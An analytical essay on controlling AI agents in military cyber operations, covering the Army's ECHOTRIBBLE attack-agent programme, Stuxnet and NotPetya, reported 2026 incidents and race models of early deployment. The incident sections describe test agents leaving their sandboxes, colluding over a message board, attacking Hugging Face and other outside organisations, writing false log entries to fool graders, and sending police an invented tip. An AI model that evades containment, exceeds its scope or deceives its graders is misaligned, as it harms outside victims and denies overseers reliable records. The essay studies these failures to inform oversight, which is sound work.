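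The theory's critics have mostly questioned its conclusion about how useful cyber operations are. Healey (2022) objected that its claim of "limited utility in practice" ignores several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that these operations always face the trilemma because they rely on secretly exploiting weaknesses, and that they become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. Even if Healey is right about their usefulness, that would not make cyber operations easier to control.

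### Does AI relax the trade-off?

AI could ease the trade-off by speeding up preparation. For the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, Sandworm's hackers needed 14 months to learn how to operate the equipment after gaining access to its controls. Much of this work is studying unfamiliar systems and looking for flaws. Models such as Mythos, which the NSA has, are good at finding flaws. If an agent could do the 14 months of preparation in two, a state could attack a year earlier or spend the extra year learning about the target, which would improve control.

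Commanders using an AI agent would still have to choose between attacking immediately and waiting to learn more about the target. However fast the agent works, they will usually know more if they give it another month. They may also have less time than they expect, because defenders can use AI to find intruders sooner.

In the publicly known attacks with AI agents, such as Vapor Panda's, the attackers used the time AI saved them to work faster and on a larger scale. These attacks don't show how much control a more patient attacker could achieve.

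AI agents may also make it harder for attackers to control the instruments they use. Maschmeyer points out that attackers can lose control of their instruments as well as their targets, since a spy may defect and a program may behave in ways its author did not foresee. The Morris worm of 1988 was meant to map the early internet harmlessly, but it spread so fast and used so much capacity that it caused massive disruption.

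AI might improve an attacker's knowledge of the target while making the attacker's own tool less predictable, because an agent that chooses its own steps can surprise its makers in more ways than a program that follows a fixed list. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger, and this may differ between a quick theft of data and an attack on a power grid.

Some of the delay is organizational rather than technical. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command takes weeks or months over operations that could help in hours because it inherited the NSA's patient culture. The article recommends giving lower levels of command more authority to act. This could speed up operations without AI, but the wait may also give lawyers time to notice that a server on the target list belongs to a hospital. A command that gives its officers both faster AI agents and more authority would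 have to build that check into another part of the process.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme would combine several of these difficulties. Biddle's report in The Intercept on October 19, 2026 brought it to wider attention. Its official name is the Agentic C2 (command and control) Framework Tool. Army Cyber Command is developing it with the Army Cyber Technology and Innovation Center and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defence nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia.

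In a public notice of July 16, the Army asked companies for a tool that could move through infrastructure by itself to find and neutralise "threats or targets". Help Net Security reports that the programme is mainly for offensive missions, citing a document for contractors that The Intercept obtained, although the notice's wording could also describe a defensive tool. The document defines neutralising a target as disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it from the system, so the request is not limited to reversible effects.

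People would make their main decisions before the attack. Operators could give the agents triggers that determine what they attack and where, and the agents would then work with minimal oversight and report back as little as possible. On its project page, the nonprofit also calls for agents that can work on air-gapped networks, where operators may be unable to send new orders.

Setting limits in advance is sensible when people can't react in time, but one weakness is that the target may change after the agent has been launched. Just Security describes a similar problem with drones. A commander sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before it arrives, and it is unclear whether the drones should hunt for them one by one. The same problem would arise for a cyber agent if the enemy moved the targeted software to a computer that a civilian ministry also used.

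The other weakness is that limits on an agent are harder to enforce in an operation than in a test. In a test, engineers can put a barrier around the agent and watch it from outside, but on an enemy's network the Army controls neither the computers nor the barriers. It would have to rely on limits that the agent carries with it, and would need to be sure that the agent could not reinterpret or remove them while looking for a way to finish its task.

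The agent would also need judgement for situations that no trigger covers. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, said armies trust a 19-year-old corporal with live ammunition because he knows enough about the world to think, "Yeah, I probably shouldn't do that." He said current public AI technology lacks this, Tom's Hardware reported. An agent's makers can write a rule against attacking hospitals, but the agent still has to recognise from inside a computer network that the network belongs to a hospital.

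The Army might use the agents more cautiously than its documents suggest. Just Security cites the Altius drone, which can run a whole mission by itself, though its operator reportedly still makes the final decision to attack. Lt. Gen. Eubank says Army Cyber Command also keeps a human in the loop for its current agents, but it may plan something different for a tool it does not yet have. Human approval requires communication with the agent, so the Army could not add this step to a mission on an air-gapped network just by changing its policy.

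The programme is at an early stage. The Army assessed 65 proposals at an event from October 6 to 8, according to Tom's Hardware. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*, a French summary of a Gizmodo article, adds that five companies presented their ideas and that one candidate for a future contract was selected on October 8. The Army has not answered Biddle's questions about unintended damage. Useful answers would include whether the agents expire after a fixed time, who can recall them, and whether anyone has tested them against a target that changes halfway through.

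Directive 3000.09 would normally require senior approval before formal development of a flying weapon that selected and attacked targets with as much freedom as ECHOTRIBBLE. ECHOTRIBBLE is a cyber capability, so it presumably doesn't need that approval under the directive.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

States lost control of hacking tools long before those tools contained AI. The two most instructive cases are Stuxnet and NotPetya. Stuxnet's makers built in careful limits, most of which NotPetya's makers left out.

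Stuxnet was a computer virus that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. It took about five years to develop. Analysts who examined the code found that it would damage equipment only if it detected a particular industrial set-up. Its makers also limited how many computers it could infect from a single USB stick and set it to expire in June 2012.

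Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in June 2010, two years before it was due to expire. It eventually reached around 100,000 computers but did little direct harm to most of them, because they weren't connected to the equipment it was designed to attack. Its limits on damage largely worked, but the failure of its limits on spread exposed an unusually carefully prepared operation.

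Sandworm released NotPetya in June 2017. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but victims had no real way to recover their data. It spread by itself and had no effective mechanism to keep it inside Ukraine. Companies that did business there carried it into their networks in other countries, and the victims included the shipping company Maersk, the drugmaker Merck and even Russian companies. The damage measurably affected Ukraine's GDP, and a White House estimate put the worldwide total at about $10 billion.

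Maschmeyer attributes NotPetya's enormous scale to a loss of control. Russia has never admitted responsibility, so outsiders can't know whether its officials expected the worm to stay in Ukraine or didn't care. They were overconfident if they expected it to stay there, but if they didn't care, better testing might not have changed their decision.

Both cases show why a tool's makers need to limit where it can go as well as what it can do. Any self-copying agent, including the one the Army wants, would pose the same problem because it would cross networks its makers have never seen.

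The comparison with earlier worms is less useful for predicting an AI agent's choices. Stuxnet followed fixed instructions, so analysts could read the code and work out when it would attack. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a large language model. A worm also stops when none of its programmed routes works, whereas an agent may invent another one. This flexibility might prevent some accidents, since an agent could recognise a hospital's records and leave, which NotPetya could not do. But it could also lead the agent to try to get around its restrictions. A defender might also plant false instructions for the agent to read, which would have had no effect on Stuxnet.

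Agents may be easier to stop than worms in one respect. The most capable models need powerful computers, so an agent on a victim's network will often depend on a model that runs somewhere else. Whoever runs the model can stop the agent by cutting off its access. NotPetya needed no outside connection once it had started. This advantage would disappear if the agent carried a smaller model or set one up on the machines it entered. Tom's Hardware cites experiments by Anthropic in which agents set up models on other hardware and copied themselves across a network. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents are supposed to be lightweight and to work without an outside connection, so the Army may be asking for a design that removes the easiest way to stop them.

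## What have the AI incidents of 2026 shown about control?

In 2026, agents from two leading AI companies broke into the systems of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's attacked several other organisations. Both companies were testing how well their models could hack and believed the agents were cut off from the internet. These are among the best-documented failures of technical control in cyber work, because the companies kept detailed records and published much of what they found.

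### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to capture a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on containment to prevent harm. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment with no direct internet access. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release.

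In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier signs that containment was failing:

- In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, and by May 26 some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both at around that time.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop.
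- On July 4, the agents' activity knocked the shared service offline. Investigators found the next day that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on July 7.

Agents had internet access again by July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

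Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company detected it largely with its own AI but did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own infrastructure, and on July 20 it realised that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack too. That was nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after the internal team had seen agents go online.

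OpenAI stopped the test on July 20 and blocked the agents' network access. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work using the same family of experimental models, but on July 29 it found another version still running and shut that down too.

OpenAI was overconfident before the attack, even though its staff had seen evidence that the agents could get out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. The staff who handled the alerts seem to have treated each one as a separate fault to repair, so nobody revised the belief that the tests were isolated.

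The company also says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be true, but testing continued both after staff received an alert in June and after they confirmed a serious compromise in July. A new rule for severe alerts may matter more. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas previously it continued unless someone found a reason to stop it.

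### Why the agents ignored their limits

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at the company investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

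The agents' instructions allowed only one way of solving each task and warned that any other would fail. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but they joined because it might help the group find a way to cheat. The limit seems to have led many agents to look for ways to hide that they had broken it, because they expected an automated grader to check their method.

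Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Persistence is useful when a task is hard but possible, but it becomes dangerous when an agent can succeed only by breaking the rules. A cyber unit often can't know in advance whether the task it has set can be done within the rules.

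Training had made the problem worse. OpenAI later found cases in which it had unintentionally rewarded models during training for getting around restrictions, and this behaviour became more common over one training run. The automated system that gave the reward checked the result but did not detect how the model had obtained it.

The two investigations differ on what the agents were looking for from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it. METR's explanation would be more worrying for a military, because an agent that tries to fool its grader is attacking the evidence its supervisors rely on, whereas an agent that looks for answers in the wrong place may still leave an accurate record of having done so.

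In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, METR found false entries about what the agent had done. All the examples METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents meant to deceive the grader rather than people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. It may be referring to different logs or attempts than METR, but METR's result strengthens the case for storing records where the agent can't change them.

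The failures also spread between agents. Of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Calculations that treat each agent's failure as independent would badly underestimate the chance of hundreds failing together.

OpenAI chose which dates METR investigated and could remove confidential information from the report. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled them. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than the account of the agents' motives.

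### Anthropic's disclosures

After OpenAI announced the attack, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on July 23, checking 141,006 runs in which Claude could have gained internet access. It found signs of a problem and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. The earliest had happened in April, about three months before Anthropic discovered it. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

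Anthropic had told these agents that they were in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, the agents were connected to the real internet and did not have to break out. Each of the three models responded differently to signs that its targets were real.

| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
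|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Continued at first, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

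Anthropic hopes that newer models respond better, since the newest of the three was the only one that stopped. But it acknowledges that the three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and evidence, and even the newest stopped only after it had broken in.

The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. The review covered every run in which Claude could have gained internet access, including those in which it never did, so this figure is not the rate at which an agent with internet access would attack outsiders.

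In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational mistake than to a problem with the models' behaviour, but in September it identified two recurring problems in that behaviour, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. Mythos 5 seems to have shown both. It reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real, then took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that the environment was simulated.

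The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic had found a fourth incident by September, and that all four occurred in tests built by the same partner. This supports the explanation that operational mistakes caused the incidents. A faulty environment gave the agents the opportunity to attack, but the models' behaviour determined how far they went. Correcting the network settings would have prevented these attacks but wouldn't have made Opus 4.7 any more likely to stop in another misconfigured environment.

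On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more cases, from a wider range of work than cyber tests. Some involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards, accesses websites* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite being told to stop before that step, and that Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server after a scientific tool hosted there returned an error. In another run, Claude sent the police a tip containing invented information. The police system marked it as spam, so nobody forwarded it.

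*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude sent the false tip on July 18 but Anthropic did not find it until September 28, 72 days later. The company had been reviewing its cyber tests since July, so an incident in another kind of work could go unnoticed for longer.

Anthropic has since restricted live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It says its new detection tools blocked all the reported cases in tests. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company already knew about those cases. A better test would use incidents that the tools' designers had never seen.

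### British tests with internet access

Britain's AI Security Institute has measured more directly how often agents act out of scope when they have the chance. In one evaluation, agents took out-of-scope actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the developers' safeguards were off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms that one incident the institute reported on August 4 involved Mythos 5 under the same conditions.

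With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent. At 8 percent, a military that ran 20 similar, independent operations would have about an 82 percent chance of at least one out-of-scope action. That figure doesn't measure how serious the action would be, which could range from reading a public web page outside the agent's assignment to breaking into a bank.

In September, the institute reported a fully simulated test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

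This result counts against the hope that newer models will stay within their limits on their own. But the test counted completed attacks, so the difference may partly reflect skill. Even if both models attempted such attacks equally often, the more capable one would succeed more often. Either explanation should concern a military, because it wants agents that succeed.

### Who limited the harm?

None of these incidents became a disaster. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). As of late July, OpenAI had found no other incident of comparable severity. Anthropic says the cases it disclosed in October had minimal real-world effects.

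This supports the view that control can fail without causing a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that the companies were in control, because other people and their systems limited much of the harm. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, a week before OpenAI knew they were involved. A public software library's security system removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour. A spam filter stopped the false police tip.

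Luck may also have helped. METR found that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on July 12, after many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended then.

The agents' goal also limited the damage. They were trying to pass a test and had no reason to shut Hugging Face down. An attack agent might have orders to disable its target. If it chose the wrong target, it would cause harm by following the rest of its orders.

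OpenAI's new procedures should help against an attack that unfolds over many hours. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity, who then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. That would leave time to interrupt much of the Hugging Face attack, which took up to 13 hours to reach its widest access. But a response that took the full hour would have come too late for Mythos 5's software, which was public for only about an hour and ran on 15 systems in that time.

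### How far do the lessons apply to militaries?

Militaries have some advantages in controlling AI. Their most sensitive networks are separate from the public internet, their staff are used to following strict procedures, and an officer can halt a mission without delaying a commercial release. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for this test, whereas a military might supervise a few dozen much more closely. The weaker, specialised models that units such as Task Force Lexington use may also be less able to escape.

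These advantages matter most when agents defend a military's own network. Even there, they may be smaller than they seem, because OpenAI's agents also had no direct internet access and got out through a service they needed for their work. The advantages shrink further when agents attack someone else's network.

An offensive agent can't have a safeguard that refuses every request to hack, so in that respect it would resemble the agents in these tests more than commercial products. But a military could remove these refusals and keep other protections. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its standard product software and instructions, which tell the model to stay within bounds, could reduce attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure by more than 99 percent. A cyber command could give its own agents similar instructions.

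OpenAI also uses a second model to review risky actions and either block them or refer them to the user. OpenAI found that this review would have caught most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. On a military mission, the reviewing model would need a clear list of permitted targets and someone available to respond. Neither is likely if the agent has to adapt to an unfamiliar network without outside communication.

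Anthropic's research model stopped attacking a company when it identified the company as real. A military agent is meant to attack real targets, so the same discovery can't serve as a warning. The agent would have to distinguish real computers it may attack from those it must leave alone.

Militaries compare worst with these companies on outside scrutiny. Hugging Face's published disclosure helped OpenAI connect the two investigations, and OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to check its own records. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, some of these incidents might still be unknown. Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation by METR of at least eight weeks, with access to employees and a wide range of transcripts.

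A military would usually keep such an incident secret, so even the victim might not know whom to contact. A classified investigation can be thorough, but METR wants outside researchers to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. A military that buys its model from a vendor would need the vendor's training records to trace the cause, even if its investigators had every necessary clearance.

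### How officials responded

The known official responses mostly addressed particular incidents. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic briefed the White House about the cases it disclosed in October and notified the agencies whose websites were involved. Philadelphia's police called the delay in learning about the false tip unacceptable, Southern reports.

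The US Army's known programmes continued. The Army asked companies for proposals for its ECHOTRIBBLE attack agent on July 16, the day Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and assessed them in early October. The following week, Lt. Gen. Eubank was still discussing how to reduce the limits on Task Force Lexington's agents over time. Commanders may have tightened their rules or delayed other work without announcing it. Eubank could also point out that his agents had not strayed, although OpenAI might have said the same about its agents before May.

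## How does rivalry between states encourage early deployment?

A state may deploy an AI system that it doesn't fully trust because it fears that a rival will deploy one first, and considers that a greater risk than deploying early. This could explain why the US Army's programmes went ahead after the incidents of 2026, even if no officer involved overestimated how well the agents obey.

### The cost of waiting

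The basic rule for deployment assumed that a state loses nothing by waiting. Let *W* be the loss it expects if it waits while a rival goes ahead. For example, if waiting brings a 20 percent chance of a setback that would cost 100, *W* is 20. Deploying is then better than waiting if

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*W*, or equivalently *p* > (*L* − *W*)/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose a state gains 10 if it deploys an AI system and keeps control of it, and loses 90 if it loses control. Without a rival, it deploys only if its estimated chance of keeping control is above 0.90. If a rival would make it lose 20 by waiting, that threshold falls to (90 − 20)/100, or 0.70. A state that accurately puts its chance of keeping control at 0.85 would have waited without a rival, but now it deploys, because it expects to lose 5 on average by deploying and 20 by waiting.

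Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give a starker example about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. In their example, the United States is 90 percent confident that it could control such a system. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own system. The chance of catastrophe is then 10 percent if it builds the system and 20 percent if it waits, so a government that cares only about its own survival will build it.

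If *W* is larger than *L*, the threshold drops below zero, and the state would deploy even a system it was certain to lose control of. Few officials would describe their position that way, but some might come close to holding it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

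Rivalry and overconfidence are separate causes of early deployment, and their effects add up. Suppose a state's true chance of keeping control is 65%, and overconfidence would raise its estimate by ten percentage points.

| Situation | Confidence in control | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate, no rival | 0.65 | 0.90 | Wait |
| Overconfident, no rival | 0.75 | 0.90 | Wait |
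| Accurate estimate, rival | 0.65 | 0.70 | Wait |
| Overconfident, rival | 0.75 | 0.70 | Deploy |

The two causes close the gap between 0.65 and 0.90 only when combined. The decision is also a mistake, because this state loses 25 on average by deploying and would have lost 20 by waiting.

A state can only estimate its loss from waiting, so it can judge its own system correctly and still deploy too early because it overrates its rival. If the true loss from waiting in the example were 5, the threshold would be 0.85. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's 1947 statement that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Intelligence agencies, rather than the system's testers, are responsible for correcting this kind of error.

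### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials and commanders a memorandum that comes close to explicitly stating the argument about waiting. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". It says the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

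The memorandum doesn't define "alignment". In AI research, the word usually means that a system pursues the goals its makers intended. If Hegseth meant this, he accepted some loss of technical control in order to move faster. But the memorandum otherwise uses the word in a bureaucratic sense, as when it tells officials to ensure existing guidance "aligns" with its directives, so he may have meant that the department should not wait for every office to agree. The sentence appears in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates, which fits either reading.

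Other parts of the memorandum are less ambiguous about the pressure on testing:

- The department wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. This is to be a "primary procurement criterion", so a vendor that needs 60 days to check a model for military use is at a disadvantage.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute. If a testing rule is only department policy, the board can set it aside.
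- Decisions about future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. The public text sets no comparable measure of how often a system exceeds its orders or fails to stop.
- Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war".

The memorandum also says the department must eliminate "blockers to" several things, including "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean that testing should happen faster or that testing is one of the blockers. Hegseth's speech at SpaceX's headquarters three days later didn't clarify which. According to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that barriers in areas including testing "are now treated as operational risks". A commander could reasonably take this as an instruction either to hire more testers or to test less.

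The department's previous AI strategy, in 2023, had a different tone. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said at its launch that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", according to an official account. If she was right, safety and performance largely go together, and a military gains little by sacrificing one for the other. The 2026 memorandum, like the race models, assumes that the two can conflict, and it states which should usually take priority.

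This is strong evidence of what the department's leaders wanted, but it doesn't show that anyone deployed a particular cyber agent too early. The public text doesn't mention offensive cyber operations, though it refers to classified annexes. One of its seven leading projects is to write a playbook for the "rapid and secure" development of agents, which shows some concern for control. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, predicts that the department will keep demanding strong cybersecurity and ways for operators to oversee and control the systems they use.

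The memorandum says that the United States already leads its adversaries in military AI and must build on that lead, but it never names China or any other rival. It therefore doesn't explain how soon a rival could catch up or how much damage would result from delaying deployment a few months for testing, both of which a reader would need to know to estimate *W*. Officials may have good classified estimates. But an instruction to treat speed as decisive applies equally to a tool that rivals are about to match and to one they are years from building.

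### The security dilemma

When one state arms itself for protection, others may feel less safe and arm themselves in turn, leaving everyone worse off. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It can arise even when states only want to defend themselves, because they cannot be sure of each other's intentions.

The decision rule shows how this could happen with AI agents. Suppose that two states would each gain 10 by deploying an agent they can control and lose 90 if they lose control of it. Each initially expects to lose 5 by waiting, so each will deploy only if its confidence in control is above 0.85. The first state's confidence is 0.86, so it deploys. The second state's confidence is only 0.75, and it would have waited, but now that its rival has deployed, it expects to lose 20 by waiting. Its threshold falls to 0.70, so it deploys too. If the first state then learns that its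 true chance of control is also 0.75, it will probably keep its agent deployed, because withdrawing now looks dangerous. Both states then expect to lose by deploying, and both would have preferred that neither had deployed.

AI makes other states' strength unusually hard to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI systems the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of their capabilities are imprecise. Each side may also have secretly broken into the other's networks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that states have an incentive to strike first that existing treaties can't address, because thieves can copy a model, its owner can hide it, and the first to deploy might gain an irreversible advantage. That argument concerns weapons based on AI as capable as people. Today's cyber agents are much less likely to provide an irreversible advantage, since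 victims can usually repair their networks and change their passwords.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports on a laboratory game that 338 people played in pairs over several rounds. Participants' odds of choosing the unsafe option were roughly 80 to 90 percent higher when their opponent had chosen it in the previous round, according to the fullest versions of the analysis.

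The experiment did not confirm the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. They had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. The result about opponents comes from a later, exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. The evidence for an effect of a player's position in the race is even weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

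Whether rivals can escape the dilemma depends on how much a state gains by racing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence would instead create a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as its rival does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

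With those figures, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. If the payoff for racing alone were 9 instead of 2, that threshold would rise to 50 percent, and if it were above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how dangerous racing is for the winner. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence could end in war, loss of control or the collapse of democracy even for the country that came first.

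Katzke and Futerman's argument probably applies less well to cyber agents. A state that uses agents while its rival abstains may collect valuable intelligence with few visible drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman also believe that inspectors could verify an agreement on superintelligence, because a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But an attack agent can run on the same model and computers as a defensive one, and a government could hide it on a laptop.

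### What the race models show

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first mathematical models of a race to build powerful AI. Several teams compete, and each trades safety against performance as in the two-state model described earlier. A team's safety level is again the probability that its AI works if it wins. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

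A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins and its AI works, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others are doing. No team in the model is overconfident, so any disaster results from risks that the teams understood and accepted.

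The surprising result concerns information. The following table applies the model's formulas to cases in which capability ranges from 0 to 2.

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

*Chance of disaster*

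Knowing more makes the race more dangerous in these cases. A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting safety, and it makes any victory riskier. When every team knows the ranking, the leader cuts safety until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. At full enmity, a leader with an advantage of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. With an advantage of 1 or more, it can choose complete safety.

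Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. Teams can then be safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent when teams know everyone's capability and 78 percent when they know only their own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues later showed that the main result depends on an assumption about winning. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Their own model of two states lets luck play a part through a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. If the states' performance levels are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

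e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

If a state leads by 0.2, it has about a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and about a 98 percent chance when *m* is 20. In highly decisive races, it is more dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. In all other races, that knowledge reduces the danger overall, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from those that discover they are close.

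This revision matters for policy because real governments are never completely ignorant of their own capabilities. It also suggests that openness would usually help in cyber operations, where a slightly better agent rarely decides a conflict. A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises, also suggests that openness helps. In it, two companies choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace.

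In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study how a state behaves when it is behind a rival and can either deploy a technology now or wait until it understands it better. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly close behind, it cuts corners to gamble on winning. Catching up would then reduce the danger to both states. Keeping a hostile rival slightly behind could therefore be riskier than leaving it far behind or letting it catch up.

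Rival states might avoid a race by making a trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the weaker state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides keep to the pact out of self-interest. When the rewards for leading are high, however, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

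All these models simplify greatly, and they fit a race to a single decisive invention better than they fit cyber operations. A cyber command deploys many agents over many years, learns from small failures and has no fixed end point. This should make patience easier, because being second with a new agent rarely means losing for good. But each time a vendor releases an AI model, officials also have a new reason to worry about falling behind.

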